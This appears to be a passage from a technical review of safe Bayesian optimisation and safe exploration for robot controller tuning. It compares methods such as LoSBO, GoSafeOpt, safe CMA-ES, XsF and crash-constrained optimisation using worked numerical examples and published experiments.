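Fiedler and colleagues propose two fixes. Real-β-SafeOpt calculates β from the formula, which restores the guarantee but still needs B. LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) does not need B, because its safety check does not use the Gaussian process.

LoSBO needs two numbers: E, the largest possible measurement error, and L, a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the safety value can change as the parameters change. If a trial gives the reading y, the true safety value for those parameters is at least y − E. For parameters at a distance d from the ones tried, it is at least y − E − L·d. If this lower bound is above the safety limit, those parameters are safe.

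If the reading is 1, E is 0.2 and L is 2, every setting within a distance of 0.4 is safe. This is certain, not just probable, as long as E and L are correct. The Gaussian process only chooses which of the safe settings to try, so a bad model can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one.

The protection is lost if the numbers are wrong. For example, if the true slope were 4 instead of 2, a setting at a distance of 0.4 could be well below the limit. Engineers cannot measure L on the robot first, because those trials would have to be safe too. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown.

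The original SafeOpt used a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, as well as the Gaussian process. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the constant because they found a kernel easier to specify. Fiedler and colleagues disagree, arguing that a Lipschitz constant is much easier to understand than a norm.

Who is right probably depends on what the robot measures. In the hole task, the score drops by about 1.9 points the moment the arm touches the bottom, so no value of L is large enough. But the clearance between the hand and the bottom shrinks by 1 cm for every centimetre of depth, which gives an L of 1. Measuring clearance instead of the score makes the task suitable for LoSBO.

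Fiedler and colleagues also suggest doubling E to avoid false alarms, where a safe setting near the limit gives an unsafe reading. The doubling is more important when the drone's flights actually differ from one another by up to a known amount, because the readings below the limit are then real violations, and a doubled E prevents them.

### Estimating the norm, and searching with more parameters

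Other work keeps the norm and tries to learn it from the trials. *PACSBO* (2024) introduced a version of SafeOpt that estimates the norm during the search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that deliberately overestimates the norm, and proves that the search itself is then safe. The paper also criticises LoSBO, because the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are unknown in practice, and estimating the Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm.

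*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up to the critique by Fiedler and colleagues, takes the stricter view that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice with a method that depends on a numerical norm limit. The two positions differ on what counts as acceptable evidence. An estimate from data can come with a proof, but engineers must be able to check the proof's own assumptions before the first trial.

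SafeOpt also scales poorly with the number of parameters because it checks every setting on a grid. With 100 values per parameter, two gains give 10,000 settings, but the 15 parameters of the simulated arm would give 10³⁰. Fiedler and colleagues consider the approach impractical beyond about three parameters. Their alternative, LoS-GP-UCB, replaces the grid with a ball of safe settings around each past trial and searches inside each ball with ordinary optimisation methods.

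This solves the computing problem, but the robot still has to explore. If every parameter ranges from 0 to 1, the settings within a safe distance of 0.4 from the midpoint make up half of all possible settings with two parameters, but less than a millionth with 15. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in controlling human and humanoid bodies. Wei, Yi and colleagues note that current safe methods become inefficient or infeasible with so many parameters, while methods for large problems ignore safety during the search.

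### Reaching a second safe region

SafeOpt expands outwards from its starting point, so it cannot cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better region on the other side. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by letting the robot interrupt a bad trial. If a controller known to be safe can take over in time, the robot can try a setting that the model does not predict to be safe.

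GoSafe first runs SafeOpt. It then starts trials from other positions and speeds to learn from which states the known controllers can keep the robot safe. After that, it tries settings from anywhere in the parameter range. During these trials, it monitors the robot's state and switches to a backup controller when the state nears the edge of the region where a backup is known to work.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of an arm that a motor rotates to keep the pole upright. They tuned two gains, using 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. In the third stage, the backup controller had to end most trials early, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. They ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never fell.

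The comparison method, EIC, discourages likely failures but permits them. It found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided these failures but needed many more trials. EIC might be the better choice for a pendulum that anyone can set upright again.

The second stage of GoSafe becomes unmanageable for robots with more complicated states, because it needs separate trials from many different starting states. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, removed it. Every safe trial already passes through many states, and the controller that passed safely through a state can take over if the robot reaches that state again. GoSafeOpt stores these pairs of controllers and states. A risky trial may continue only while some stored pair satisfies

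pessimistic margin ≥ L·(distance to the stored state + Ξ)

Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements, and L here limits how fast safety changes with the state. Ignoring speed, suppose a stored movement keeps the hand at least 6 cm from a wall, L is 1, and the hand can move 1 cm between measurements. The new movement may then continue while it stays within 5 cm of the stored state.

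Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka robot arm with seven joints, which had to follow a path close to a wall. They tuned three stiffness parameters, one for each direction. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never broke the safety limit, and it ended up following the path better than with the manufacturer's settings. A version of SafeOpt was equally safe but found a worse controller. For 150 trials without a failure, the same calculation as before gives an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. Two of the three best stiffness values were at the top of the permitted range, so an even better controller may lie outside it.

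In one simulated task, GoSafeOpt was safe 99.9% of the time on average, and its failures occurred in the ordinary SafeOpt steps, not in the risky trials with a backup. In another task, it had no unsafe trials in 20 runs, while EIC reached similar performance but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

The critique of SafeOpt applies here too, because both methods need the same norm limit. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify. They chose a range for the model's settings with a simulator, then adjusted them in careful experiments on the arm. This is sensible engineering, but a robot with no tolerance for failure could not be tuned this way.

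A backup controller also protects only against harm that depends on the robot's state at each moment, such as its distance from a wall. The gear fatigue on Leo accumulates, so it could exceed its limit even if every part of the trial looked acceptable. Sukhija and colleagues exclude constraints on accumulated harm from their guarantee.

### Robots that skid

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt assume that the same controller, started from the same state, always produces the same movement. For a rover on sand or an arm pushing an unfamiliar object, the movement can vary between runs. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of noise, which affects the robot's movement as well as its measurements.

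Suppose a rover drives along a ledge with a drop one step to its left. On each move, it has a 90% chance of reaching the intended spot, a 5% chance of skidding one step left, and a 5% chance of skidding one step right. Every intended spot is safe, so a method that ignores skidding would approve a ten-move route, even though the rover has about a 40% chance of going over the edge.

Shinde and colleagues model the unknown danger with a Gaussian process and apply three tests before the robot moves to a new state. The state itself must be safe. The robot must have a guaranteed way back to where it started, so it cannot get trapped. It must also be able to reach the state without the risk of skidding anywhere that fails the first two tests. On the ledge, the rover would have to stay at least one step further from the drop.

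They first developed the method for a limited number of separate states, then relaxed it for continuous movement and extended it to objects whose weight, stability or friction the robot does not know. They tested it extensively in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm.

The method drops the assumption that movement is repeatable, but it requires the probability of each outcome of a move in advance. For a rover on unfamiliar ground, that includes the probability of skidding, before it has driven there. The robot must also be able to observe its own state fully and start in a region where it can always stay safe. The method still needs a limit on the norm of the safety function.

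## An evolution strategy that moves its samples back towards safe ones

SafeOpt tries one setting at a time and becomes impractical beyond a few policy parameters. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts CMA-ES, which draws batches of samples from a search distribution. The adapted method, safe CMA-ES, checks each sample before the trial and, if it is too far from any known safe sample, moves it closer.

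### One round of safe CMA-ES

The method needs safe seeds, which are settings that engineers already know to be safe. Every trial returns a score and a safety value, such as the peak force, which must not exceed a limit. Each round then has four steps:

1. The software fits a Gaussian process to the safety values from the last five rounds. It finds the steepest slope of the prediction within three standard deviations of the mean in every direction. This slope is the estimated rate L, a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant.
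2. Around each safe sample from those rounds it draws a ball with radius (limit − measured value)/L. If there are several constraints, it uses the smallest radius.
3. It draws new samples from the Gaussian search distribution. A sample inside any ball stays where it is. Any other sample moves in a straight line towards the centre of the ball whose edge is closest, and stops at the edge.
4. The robot runs the samples, and CMA-ES updates its mean and covariance from the positions the robot actually tried.

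Suppose the limit is 5, a safe sample has a measured safety value of 4, and the rate is 2. The safety value can rise by 1 before it reaches the limit, so the radius is 0.5. If this is the closest ball to a new sample and the sample is 2 from its centre, the software moves the sample towards the centre until it is 0.5 away.

The method measures distance in standard deviations of the search distribution, not in the original units of the parameters. This is useful because a single rate has to cover the steepest direction. If force rises ten times faster with one parameter than with another, a ball in the original units has to be small in both directions. But if the search distribution is ten times narrower in the steep direction, the two slopes are equal after rescaling. A ball in the rescaled units is an ellipse in the original ones, and it reaches much further along the gentle direction.

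### Corrections and a cautious start

The estimated rate can be too low, which makes the balls too large. Two multipliers raise it when it seems unreliable.

The first depends on the number of past trials, N. Until the method has five full rounds of data, it multiplies the rate by 10^(1/N). This raises the rate by 26% when the method has only its ten safe seeds, and by 7% after three rounds of eight samples.

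The second responds to violations. If a share v of the latest batch was unsafe, the method multiplies the rate by 10^v, so a batch with half its samples unsafe makes every ball about three times smaller. After a round without violations, the multiplier shrinks again, more slowly when there are more parameters. Recovering from that batch takes three safe rounds with five parameters and ten with 20.

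Both corrections made a difference in tests. Without the first correction, the search occasionally tried unsafe samples on a five-parameter problem that it otherwise handled safely. The second correction can act only after the robot has failed at least once.

For the first round, the method also sets a minimum rate of 100. It places the mean on the safe seed with the best score and narrows the spread until at least 90% of samples should fall inside a ball without being moved.

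The minimum of 100 is a fixed number, so its effect depends on the units. Measuring a distance in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the true rate by 1,000 but leaves the minimum unchanged. In one of the benchmarks below, the true rate at the start was 2, so the minimum made the starting spread about 50 times narrower than necessary. On a robot, this would waste trials. If the true rate were far above 100 and there were too few seeds to reveal it, the spread would be too wide and something could break.

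### Fewer unsafe trials, slower progress

Uchida and colleagues tested the method on four standard mathematical functions with 5 and 20 parameters. They repeated each search 50 times, with ten safe seeds per search. They compared it with ordinary CMA-ES, CMA-ES with a general method for handling constraints, and CMA-ES with violation avoidance, which redraws a sample if the nearest past sample was unsafe.

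| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unsafe | A score worse than the median of random points | A first parameter above zero |
| Evaluations per search | 1,000 | 50,000 or 200,000 |
| Safe CMA-ES, 5 parameters | No unsafe evaluations in over 75% of searches | Median of zero on every function |
| Safe CMA-ES, 20 parameters | Some early unsafe evaluations on two functions, then none | Median of zero on every function |
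| Rivals | Violation avoidance hardly better than ordinary CMA-ES | Unsafe evaluations kept accumulating |

The second test is hard because the best solution lies on the safety limit. A Gaussian centred there puts half its samples on the unsafe side, however narrow it becomes.

Avoiding unsafe samples often slowed the search. On most functions in the second test, safe CMA-ES needed more evaluations than the other methods, and on one 20-parameter function it needed almost twice as many. In the first test, it was slower on the simplest 20-parameter function but faster on another, because moving samples towards safe ones also moved them towards better scores.

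A median of zero is less reassuring than it sounds, because it allows unsafe evaluations in almost half of the 50 searches.

Uchida and colleagues also compared the method with three methods related to SafeOpt. Two of them check every point on a grid and took too long to compute as the number of parameters grew. The third, which uses a swarm of moving search points instead, ran fast enough but made no progress on two functions that its Gaussian process modelled poorly.

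### How noise changes the radius

Safe CMA-ES assumes that safety measurements have no noise. In the earlier example, a limit of 5, a reading of 4 and a rate of 2 gave a radius of 0.5. If the true value were 4.6, the radius should be 0.2. A sample at a distance of 0.4 would still count as safe, although its true value could be as high as 5.4.

The readings that noise makes look safest also produce the largest balls. Suppose 40 past samples all have a true value of 4.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest reading would be about 3.95 on average, which gives a radius of 0.52. New samples can then move furthest from the sample whose safety the sensor has overstated most, much as a ranking favours samples whose scores were most improved by noise.

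Noise can also make the method too cautious. Its Gaussian process has the noise set to zero, so the predicted curve passes through every reading. If two samples 0.1 apart give readings of 4.0 and 4.6, the curve must have a slope of at least 6 somewhere between them, even if the true rate is 2. With a rate of 6, the ball around the first sample has a radius of only 0.17. Without tests on noisy measurements, it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger on a robot.

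LoSBO avoids oversized balls by subtracting the largest possible measurement error, E, from the margin. With E = 0.6, the radius in the example would be the correct 0.2. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and tried it on a real car.

The car, an Opel Astra, had to steer itself around a test track at up to about 55 km/h. It was allowed to stray at most 2 m from its path, and after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 m, its rate of turn could not exceed 0.2 radians per second. The method stayed within these limits in every trial. It first tuned one steering parameter in 15 trials, which improved performance by 70%. It then tuned three in 13 trials, which improved performance by about 28% over that search's starting point.

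E and L came from outside the search. Menn and colleagues set L with expert knowledge and simulations, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* also recommends using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. During the drives, a communication fault sent some false readings to the optimiser. The car stayed within its limits, but the guarantee does not cover errors larger than E. Even without the fault, 28 trials with no violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

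### Why a collision signal is not enough

A sensor that outputs 0 for no contact and 1 for a collision has no finite rate because its value jumps, as the score does in the hole task.

With such a sensor, safe CMA-ES would treat every sample after the first round as safe until the robot hit something. Before the first collision, every reading is 0, so the fitted curve has a slope of zero. The minimum of 100 no longer applies after the first round, and a rate of zero gives a ball of unlimited size.

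A continuous margin, such as the distance to the wall, avoids this. Engineers can measure it with a distance sensor or calculate it from the joint angles and a map of the workspace. Uchida and colleagues list jumps in the safety value as a problem for future work.

Uchida and colleagues do not prove that their method is safe. Even with a continuous margin, the estimated rate is based only on past trials, so a steep region that no trial has reached does not affect the fitted curve.

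### Work since 2024

Uchida and colleagues also left realistic problems to future work. Engineers can already try the method as a ready-made sampler in OptunaHub, a public collection of optimisation tools. The user supplies safe seeds with their scores and safety values, a safety limit, and a function that measures safety.

The closest follow-up, *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026), adapts the idea to problems where every parameter is an on/off switch, such as whether to include a drug in a combination. It is also not a robot experiment. Its method, safe ASNG, measures distance as the number of switches that differ. The rate is the largest change in predicted safety from flipping one switch, and the method moves a dangerous sample closer to a safe one by flipping switches back.

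Safe ASNG is much more conservative than safe CMA-ES when data are scarce. With ten safe seeds and 25 switches, it multiplies the estimated rate by about 9, whereas safe CMA-ES would multiply it by only 1.26. But it also reduces the estimate if the safe region would otherwise contain only solutions already tried. Suppose the largest safety margin so far is 3 and the estimated rate is 5. The method lowers the rate to 3 so that it can flip one switch from that solution. This keeps the search from getting stuck, but the original estimate implies that the flip could be unsafe.

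The 2026 experiments used up to 50 switches, ran 25 searches per setting, and stopped any search that reached 100 unsafe evaluations. When the goal and the safety constraint conflicted, the other methods reached that limit, while safe ASNG found the best safe solution. The constraints were easy to model, however, because flipping one switch changed the safety value by at most 1, however the other switches were set. The measurements again had no noise.

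### Spare robots as a budget of failures

Even one unsafe trial may be unacceptable in medicine, but Uchida and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can prepare several robots of the same type. The number of robots then limits the number of unsafe trials.

Even with a few spare robots, the failure rate must be low. A search with four robots can lose three and still have one that works. To have a 95% chance of losing no more than three in 1,000 trials, its average failure rate must be at most about 0.14%. Safe CMA-ES's decisions do not depend on how many robots are left. After a batch with failures, it samples more conservatively, but by the same amount whether ten robots remain or one.

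*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents XsF, a method that adapts its search to the number of failures still allowed. XsF sets a required probability of safety for the next trial and adjusts it between 1% and 99%, using a transformed scale. After a failure, it moves the requirement towards 99% by a fraction 1/b of the remaining distance, where b is the number of failures left, so with one left it moves all the way. Every trial also pulls the requirement back towards 1%, more strongly when many failures and few trials remain. XsF therefore takes risks early and when it has failures to spare.

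On a six-parameter test function, with 100 trials and a budget of ten failures, XsF completed 90 safe trials on average. Two other methods, which did not take the budget into account, completed 68 and 61 before they had to stop, and they found worse solutions. With ten parameters, XsF completed only 28 safe trials, while the other methods completed 15 and 16. XsF also found a better controller than the other methods for balancing a simulated pole on a cart.

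XsF can exceed its failure budget. Once the budget is used up, XsF requires each trial to have a 99% chance of being safe, so if 50 trials remain at exactly that level, the chance of at least one more failure is about 40%. For safety-critical tasks, Marco and colleagues recommend methods with a budget of zero.

Losing a robot can also slow down the rest of the search. In *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (2011), Allmendinger and Knowles simulated 30 robots that tested solutions in parallel. Each fatal trial permanently removed one robot. With 15 left, the same number of trials takes twice as long. On the hardest problems, a fairly traditional algorithm lost all its robots after about 25 of the 200 planned rounds. The search did best when it varied its solutions less randomly and kept the best ones from earlier rounds.

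Spare robots are useful only if the robot is the main thing at risk. If a failure could injure someone, for example by dropping a heavy object on their foot, having spares does not make four such failures acceptable.

### A distribution that contains only stable controllers

Safe CMA-ES draws samples freely and then corrects them. *Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation* (Khader, Yin and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a search distribution that cannot produce an unstable controller.

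Their controller acts like a set of springs and dampers. The main spring and damper apply the force

force = −S·(position − goal) − D·velocity

where S is the stiffness and D is the damping. Further springs and dampers change how the arm moves along the way. If S and D are positive, the spring pulls the hand towards the goal and the damper removes energy, so the motion settles. A negative stiffness would push the hand away from the goal.

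A Gaussian search distribution can produce negative stiffness values. If the stiffness has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, about 2.3% of samples are negative, and 29% of batches of 15 contain at least one. Khader and colleagues use a Wishart distribution, which produces only symmetric positive-definite matrices. For a robot that moves in several directions, stiffness is a matrix, and positive-definite matrices are the equivalent of positive numbers. After each batch, they average the matrices from the best three samples. An average of positive-definite matrices is also positive definite, so the next distribution also produces only positive-definite matrices.

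A two-armed YuMi robot learned to put a peg 27 mm wide into a hole 27.5 mm wide. It ran 15 trials per round and succeeded in 11 of them in round 20. In simulation, the robot's hand stayed within a much smaller area during the first ten rounds than it did with VICES, a method without a stability guarantee.

Noise cannot weaken this guarantee, because stability depends on the parameters, not on measurements. There is also no rate to estimate. The guarantee does require an accurate model of the arm, and the surroundings must not add energy of their own. This excludes surroundings with a moving machine and may exclude those with a person who pushes back.

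Stability is also narrower than safety. If the goal lies 10 cm behind a wall and the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, the hand presses on the wall with 100 N even though the controller is stable, so a force limit would need a separate check.

The restricted controller also limits what the robot can learn. It failed at one simulated task in which the block had to take a more complicated path, though VICES failed too. In the simulated peg task, it succeeded only when Khader and colleagues started it with carefully chosen stiffness and damping.

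### Checking every sample in a cautious simulator

Constrained REPS, which Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, introduced in 2016, uses a simulator to find a safer search distribution before the real robot moves. Like MORE, it raises the expected score while limiting the KL divergence from the old distribution. It adds a limit on the expected share of unsafe samples. The weight of each sample in the update is proportional to

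exp((score − γ·unsafe)/η)

where unsafe is 1 for an unsafe sample and 0 for a safe one. The algorithm chooses γ and η to satisfy its limits. If γ/η is 2, an unsafe sample gets only 14% of the weight of a safe one with the same score.

The robot was a tracked search-and-rescue rover that had to cross a wooden pallet by tilting its four flippers. Six policy parameters controlled the flippers, and the score was the distance travelled in 30 seconds. A trial was unsafe if the rover tipped over, hit something hard or struck a delicate part such as a sensor.

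Pecka and colleagues designed the simulator so that it may reject a safe sample but must never approve an unsafe one. If an important property such as friction is uncertain, engineers run the simulation with several values and use the worst result.

The search required an average safety of at least 80%, but most simulated batches fell short. The safe settings formed an irregular region, and a Gaussian fitted to them also covered unsafe settings nearby. Without this requirement, average safety quickly dropped to almost zero because the fastest ways over the pallet ended in hard landings.

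An average of 80% safe samples would be far too low for a real robot, since about 13 trials in a batch of 64 would be unsafe. Pecka and colleagues therefore tested each sample in the simulator before the rover ran it, and replaced any sample that failed. Narrowing the distribution mainly saved computing time. Finding ten safe samples takes about 14 draws if 70% pass the test, and 200 if 5% pass.

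After about 2,000 simulated trials, the rover did two rounds of ten real trials. The average score was 0.73 in the first round and 0.85 in the second, compared with 0.80 in the simulator. The real trials corrected the simulator's errors about speed, but they did not update its safety checks. If the simulator had wrongly classed a dangerous movement as safe, it would have done so again in the next round.

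## A jumping quadruped whose crashed trials give no score

Most of the methods so far need even unsafe trials to return a score. But if a robot falls over or someone presses the emergency stop, the trial ends early and its data may be useless. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, where Solo, a lightweight four-legged robot, was learning to jump as high as possible.

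High jumps need a lot of current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops and the control boards switch off every motor, so the robot lands badly and crashes. The trial then gives no usable height or current reading. A ranking-based algorithm could place the trial last, but Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the scores, so it needs a numerical score for the crash, which roboticists usually have to invent.

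### Choosing a penalty

If the penalty for crashing is too low, a robot can score higher by crashing than by finishing the trial. Suppose a walking robot loses 1 point per second for effort, and an episode lasts 20 seconds. A complete walk scores −20, while a fall after two seconds scores −2. If the penalty for falling is below 18 points, the robot scores higher by falling. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this problem on a simulated pendulum. It suggests using positive rewards instead of negative ones, so that the robot always loses reward by ending a trial early.

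A very large penalty causes a different problem, because a Gaussian process predicts similar scores for similar settings. Suppose a robot has tried three values of one parameter, x. It jumped 60 cm at x = 1 and 70 cm at x = 2, and crashed at x = 3. At the untried values 1.5 and 2.5, it would jump 65 and 75 cm. The model uses the kernel from the first section with a length of 1, no noise and a default prediction of 60 cm.

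| Score entered for the crash | Predicted height at 1.5 | Predicted height at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 76 cm | 37 cm |
| −1,000 cm | 227 cm | −456 cm |
| 46 cm | 69 cm | 60 cm |

If a crash is scored as −1,000, the curve drops so steeply towards it that the curve bulges upwards further back. The model then predicts a jump of 227 cm between two settings that gave 60 and 70 cm, and it rejects the best safe setting in the example. Clipping the score would shrink the bulge, but could make a crash look no worse than a poor jump.

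The 46 in the last row comes from a rule that *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) uses instead of a fixed penalty. The rule takes the lower of the model's predictions for the crashed setting and the current setting, then subtracts three standard deviations. Here the prediction is 68 cm and the standard deviation is 7.4 cm, assuming that the model's default spread is 10 cm. The crash then counts as surprisingly bad without badly distorting the model's curve.

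They tested the rule by tuning controllers for a system of water tanks, which stopped a trial if the water rose too high. With a limit of 7.5 litres, none of the 33 trials crashed and performance improved by about a third. With a limit of 6.1 litres, three trials crashed and the final result was similar. A search over five parameters instead of two improved performance by about half in 54 trials, without a crash. Taking small steps from a working controller probably did more than the rule to prevent crashes, since the rule has no effect until one happens.

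Ending a trial can act as a penalty even when there is no explicit one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop the robot during training. The algorithm treated each stop as the end of all future reward, so the robot learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to end the episode but still count the estimated reward from that point on. This suits a stop by a cautious supervisor better than a real crash, after which the robot could not have continued.

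*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) penalizes attempts that stall but limits the penalty to half the reward for success, so a successful attempt at a manipulation task always ranks above a failed one. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the penalty still separates those that kept acting from those that stalled, so the algorithm can learn from the group. Such a limit is easy to set when success has a fixed value, but harder for jumping, where the maximum height is unknown.

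### Learning from the crash and the current

Marco and colleagues fit their model of jump height only to successful jumps, so crashes get no score. A separate model estimates the danger, which for the quadruped Solo is g, the sum of the peak currents in its eight motors. The robot crashes if g exceeds a threshold c, which nobody knows in advance.

A successful jump gives a current reading, y, and also shows that g is below c. A crash shows only that g is above c. The model scores how well each possible value of g fits a result:

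- **Success:** N(y; g, σ²) if g is at most c, and 0 otherwise
- **Crash:** 1 if g is at least c, and 0 otherwise

N is the Gaussian density and σ is the measurement noise. Every value above the threshold fits a crash equally well, so the designer doesn't have to decide how bad the crash was.

Suppose the model predicts 100 A for a setting, with a standard deviation of 10 A, and the crash threshold is 110 A. The chance of a crash is 16%. A crash rules out values below 110 A, which raises the prediction to about 115 A and reduces the standard deviation to 4.5 A. It also changes the predictions for similar settings. If a similar setting started with the same prediction and a correlation of 0.8 with the first, its predicted current rises to 112 A and its chance of success falls from 84% to 38%.

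To choose the next trial, the method multiplies the expected improvement in height by the chance of success. A setting with an expected improvement of 10 cm and a 30% chance of success gets 3 points. One with 4 cm and 90% gets 3.6, so the robot tries it first. But if the riskier setting had an expected improvement of 15 cm, it would get 4.5 points and the robot would try it first, even with a 70% chance of a crash.

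The method estimates the threshold from the same trials. The threshold must be above the highest current in any successful jump, and the method starts by assuming it is only slightly higher. The method rules out good jumps if the estimate is too low and allows jumps that will crash if it is too high.

The model also assumes that each setting either always crashes or never does. If the same setting succeeded once and crashed once, no single value of g could fit both results. This is a weakness near the threshold, where small differences in current between jumps could decide the outcome. A crash with another cause, such as a slipping foot, would wrongly count as evidence of high current.

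### Simulated benchmarks

Marco and colleagues compared the method with others on three test functions, where safe and unsafe blocks alternate in a chessboard pattern. They ran 100 searches of 100 trials for each function. The table shows the average share of safe trials.

| Method | 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fixed penalty | 70% | 65% | 53% |
| Crash model | 79% | 69% | 78% |
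| EIC | 75% | 48% | 93% |
| PIBU | 96% | 81% | 86% |
| SafeOpt | 100% | Not computed | Not computed |

With ten parameters, the high penalty was hardly safer than choosing settings at random, which would be safe half the time. Two other penalties, based on the first score and on the worst score so far, did no better. The crash model had more safe trials than any of the three penalties on every function, and it found better solutions.

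PIBU, which learns only whether each trial succeeded, crashed less often than the crash model on all three functions because it explored close to its starting point. This also made it miss better regions on the functions with two and six parameters. SafeOpt never left the safe block where it started. EIC found better solutions than the crash model on the functions with two and ten parameters, but it was given the threshold and received the true safety value even after a crash.

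The crash model's threshold estimates were off by about 5% of the safety value's full range. On average they were slightly too high, which is riskier than being too low.

### Fifty jumps and ten crashes

On the real robot, a planner calculated the jump from an approximate model, and a feedback controller corrected errors during the jump. The search tuned four parameters of this controller: how strongly the knees and hips initially reacted to errors in position, and how strongly they damped the motion. A motion-capture system measured the highest point the centre of the body reached.

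Ten of the 50 jumps crashed, all at settings with strong position control. Between the 12th and 34th jumps, the robot mostly jumped high but sometimes crashed. After that, the search moved to safer settings with lower jumps. The best jump was the 26th, at a setting close to those where the robot crashed. Marco and colleagues point out that a current limit set too cautiously by hand could have kept the search away from such jumps.

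Marco and colleagues repeated the best setting ten times. The jumps averaged 0.784 m with a standard deviation of 2.3 mm, so the original result was not luck. Earlier work with extensive manual tuning had reached 0.65 m on the same robot. They describe the extra 13 cm as a 34% improvement, measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 m. Measured from the floor, the improvement is 21%. They do not report how many crashes the manual tuning caused, so we can't tell which method was less damaging to the robot.

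The model estimated the threshold at 112.34 A. The ten repeated jumps averaged 104.48 A with a standard deviation of 1.32 A, which puts the average about six standard deviations below the estimate. No crash produced a current reading that could confirm the threshold, so the true margin is uncertain. The motors may also reach their peaks at different moments, so the estimate applies to this kind of jump and is not a general limit for the electronics. Marco and colleagues suggest storing the estimate for use in later safety mechanisms.

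### Permitting crashes or starting from a safe setting

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, distinguish constrained optimisation, which may break limits during the search as long as the final solution respects them, from safe optimisation, in which every trial must respect them. A failure budget, as in XsF, lies between the two. Crash constraints add the problem that a failed trial returns no score.

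The method that Marco and colleagues used on Solo permits crashes and learns from them. It can start from an unknown setting, and until it finds one that works, it tries whichever seems most likely to succeed. SafeOpt needs a known safe setting and a known limit, but aims to avoid unsafe trials. Allowing ten crashes to get a better jump may be reasonable on a light robot that survives them, but not on a drone that the first crash could destroy.

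Safe exploration and crash constraints are still uncommon on real machines. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on hardware. Of these, 16 used safe exploration, five used crash constraints, and 57 used the basic method without any extension.

### A damaged humanoid with predictions from simulation

After an accident, engineers may no longer know any safe setting. *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) studies this situation with a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot that costs about €250,000. The robot had to crawl as fast as possible with damaged joints while keeping the total contact force within a limit.

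Their method extends Intelligent Trial-and-Error, which had helped a damaged six-legged robot find a new gait in about a dozen trials. Before any damage, a simulation of the intact robot produces about 1,500 ways of crawling and records the speed and contact force of each. After the damage, the search chooses from this collection by multiplying expected improvement by the chance of staying within the force limit. The search on Solo does the same multiplication, but here an unsafe trial still returns its speed and force.

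Each trial corrects the simulation's predictions. Suppose the force limit is 350 N, and the simulation predicts 300 N for one crawl and 310 N for a similar one. The damaged robot tries the first and measures 360 N, which is 60 N more than predicted. If the errors for the two crawls have a correlation of 0.8, the prediction for the second rises by 48 N to 358 N, and the search will probably avoid it.

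Papaspyros and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, with 30 trials per search. With the original algorithm, which optimized only for speed, a typical search exceeded the force limit in about 29 of the 30 trials. A version with low force as a second goal still had more than 22 unsafe trials. The new method had fewer than ten for three kinds of damage, and 14 when the robot had a locked shoulder and a bent elbow.

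Papaspyros and colleagues call this "only a handful of unsafe trials". That description is generous, because up to 14 of 30 trials overload an expensive robot. Exceeding the limit does not necessarily break anything, though. The team chose the limit after preliminary experiments on how force relates to the robot's behaviour at high speed.

The new method also found faster safe crawls than the other two, although the difference was not statistically significant for the locked shoulder and bent elbow. The comparison includes only crawls within the force limit, so it does not show how much the limit reduced the robot's top speed. It probably reduced it somewhat, because the original algorithm's best crawls were unsafe.

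### Recent work on learning from failed trials

A large neural network usually cannot learn much from a single failure. *Fail2Progress* (2025) therefore simulates many situations similar to the one in which a real robot failed, and favours those expected to improve the network most.

Recorded failures can also improve a robot's behaviour directly, but the robot has to fail first to produce them. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a robot arm used 50 failed attempts and 50 successful or corrected ones to learn to pick up a yellow cube. It succeeded in 46 of 50 trials when guided by what the software had learned from the failures, and in 25 of 50 without this guidance.

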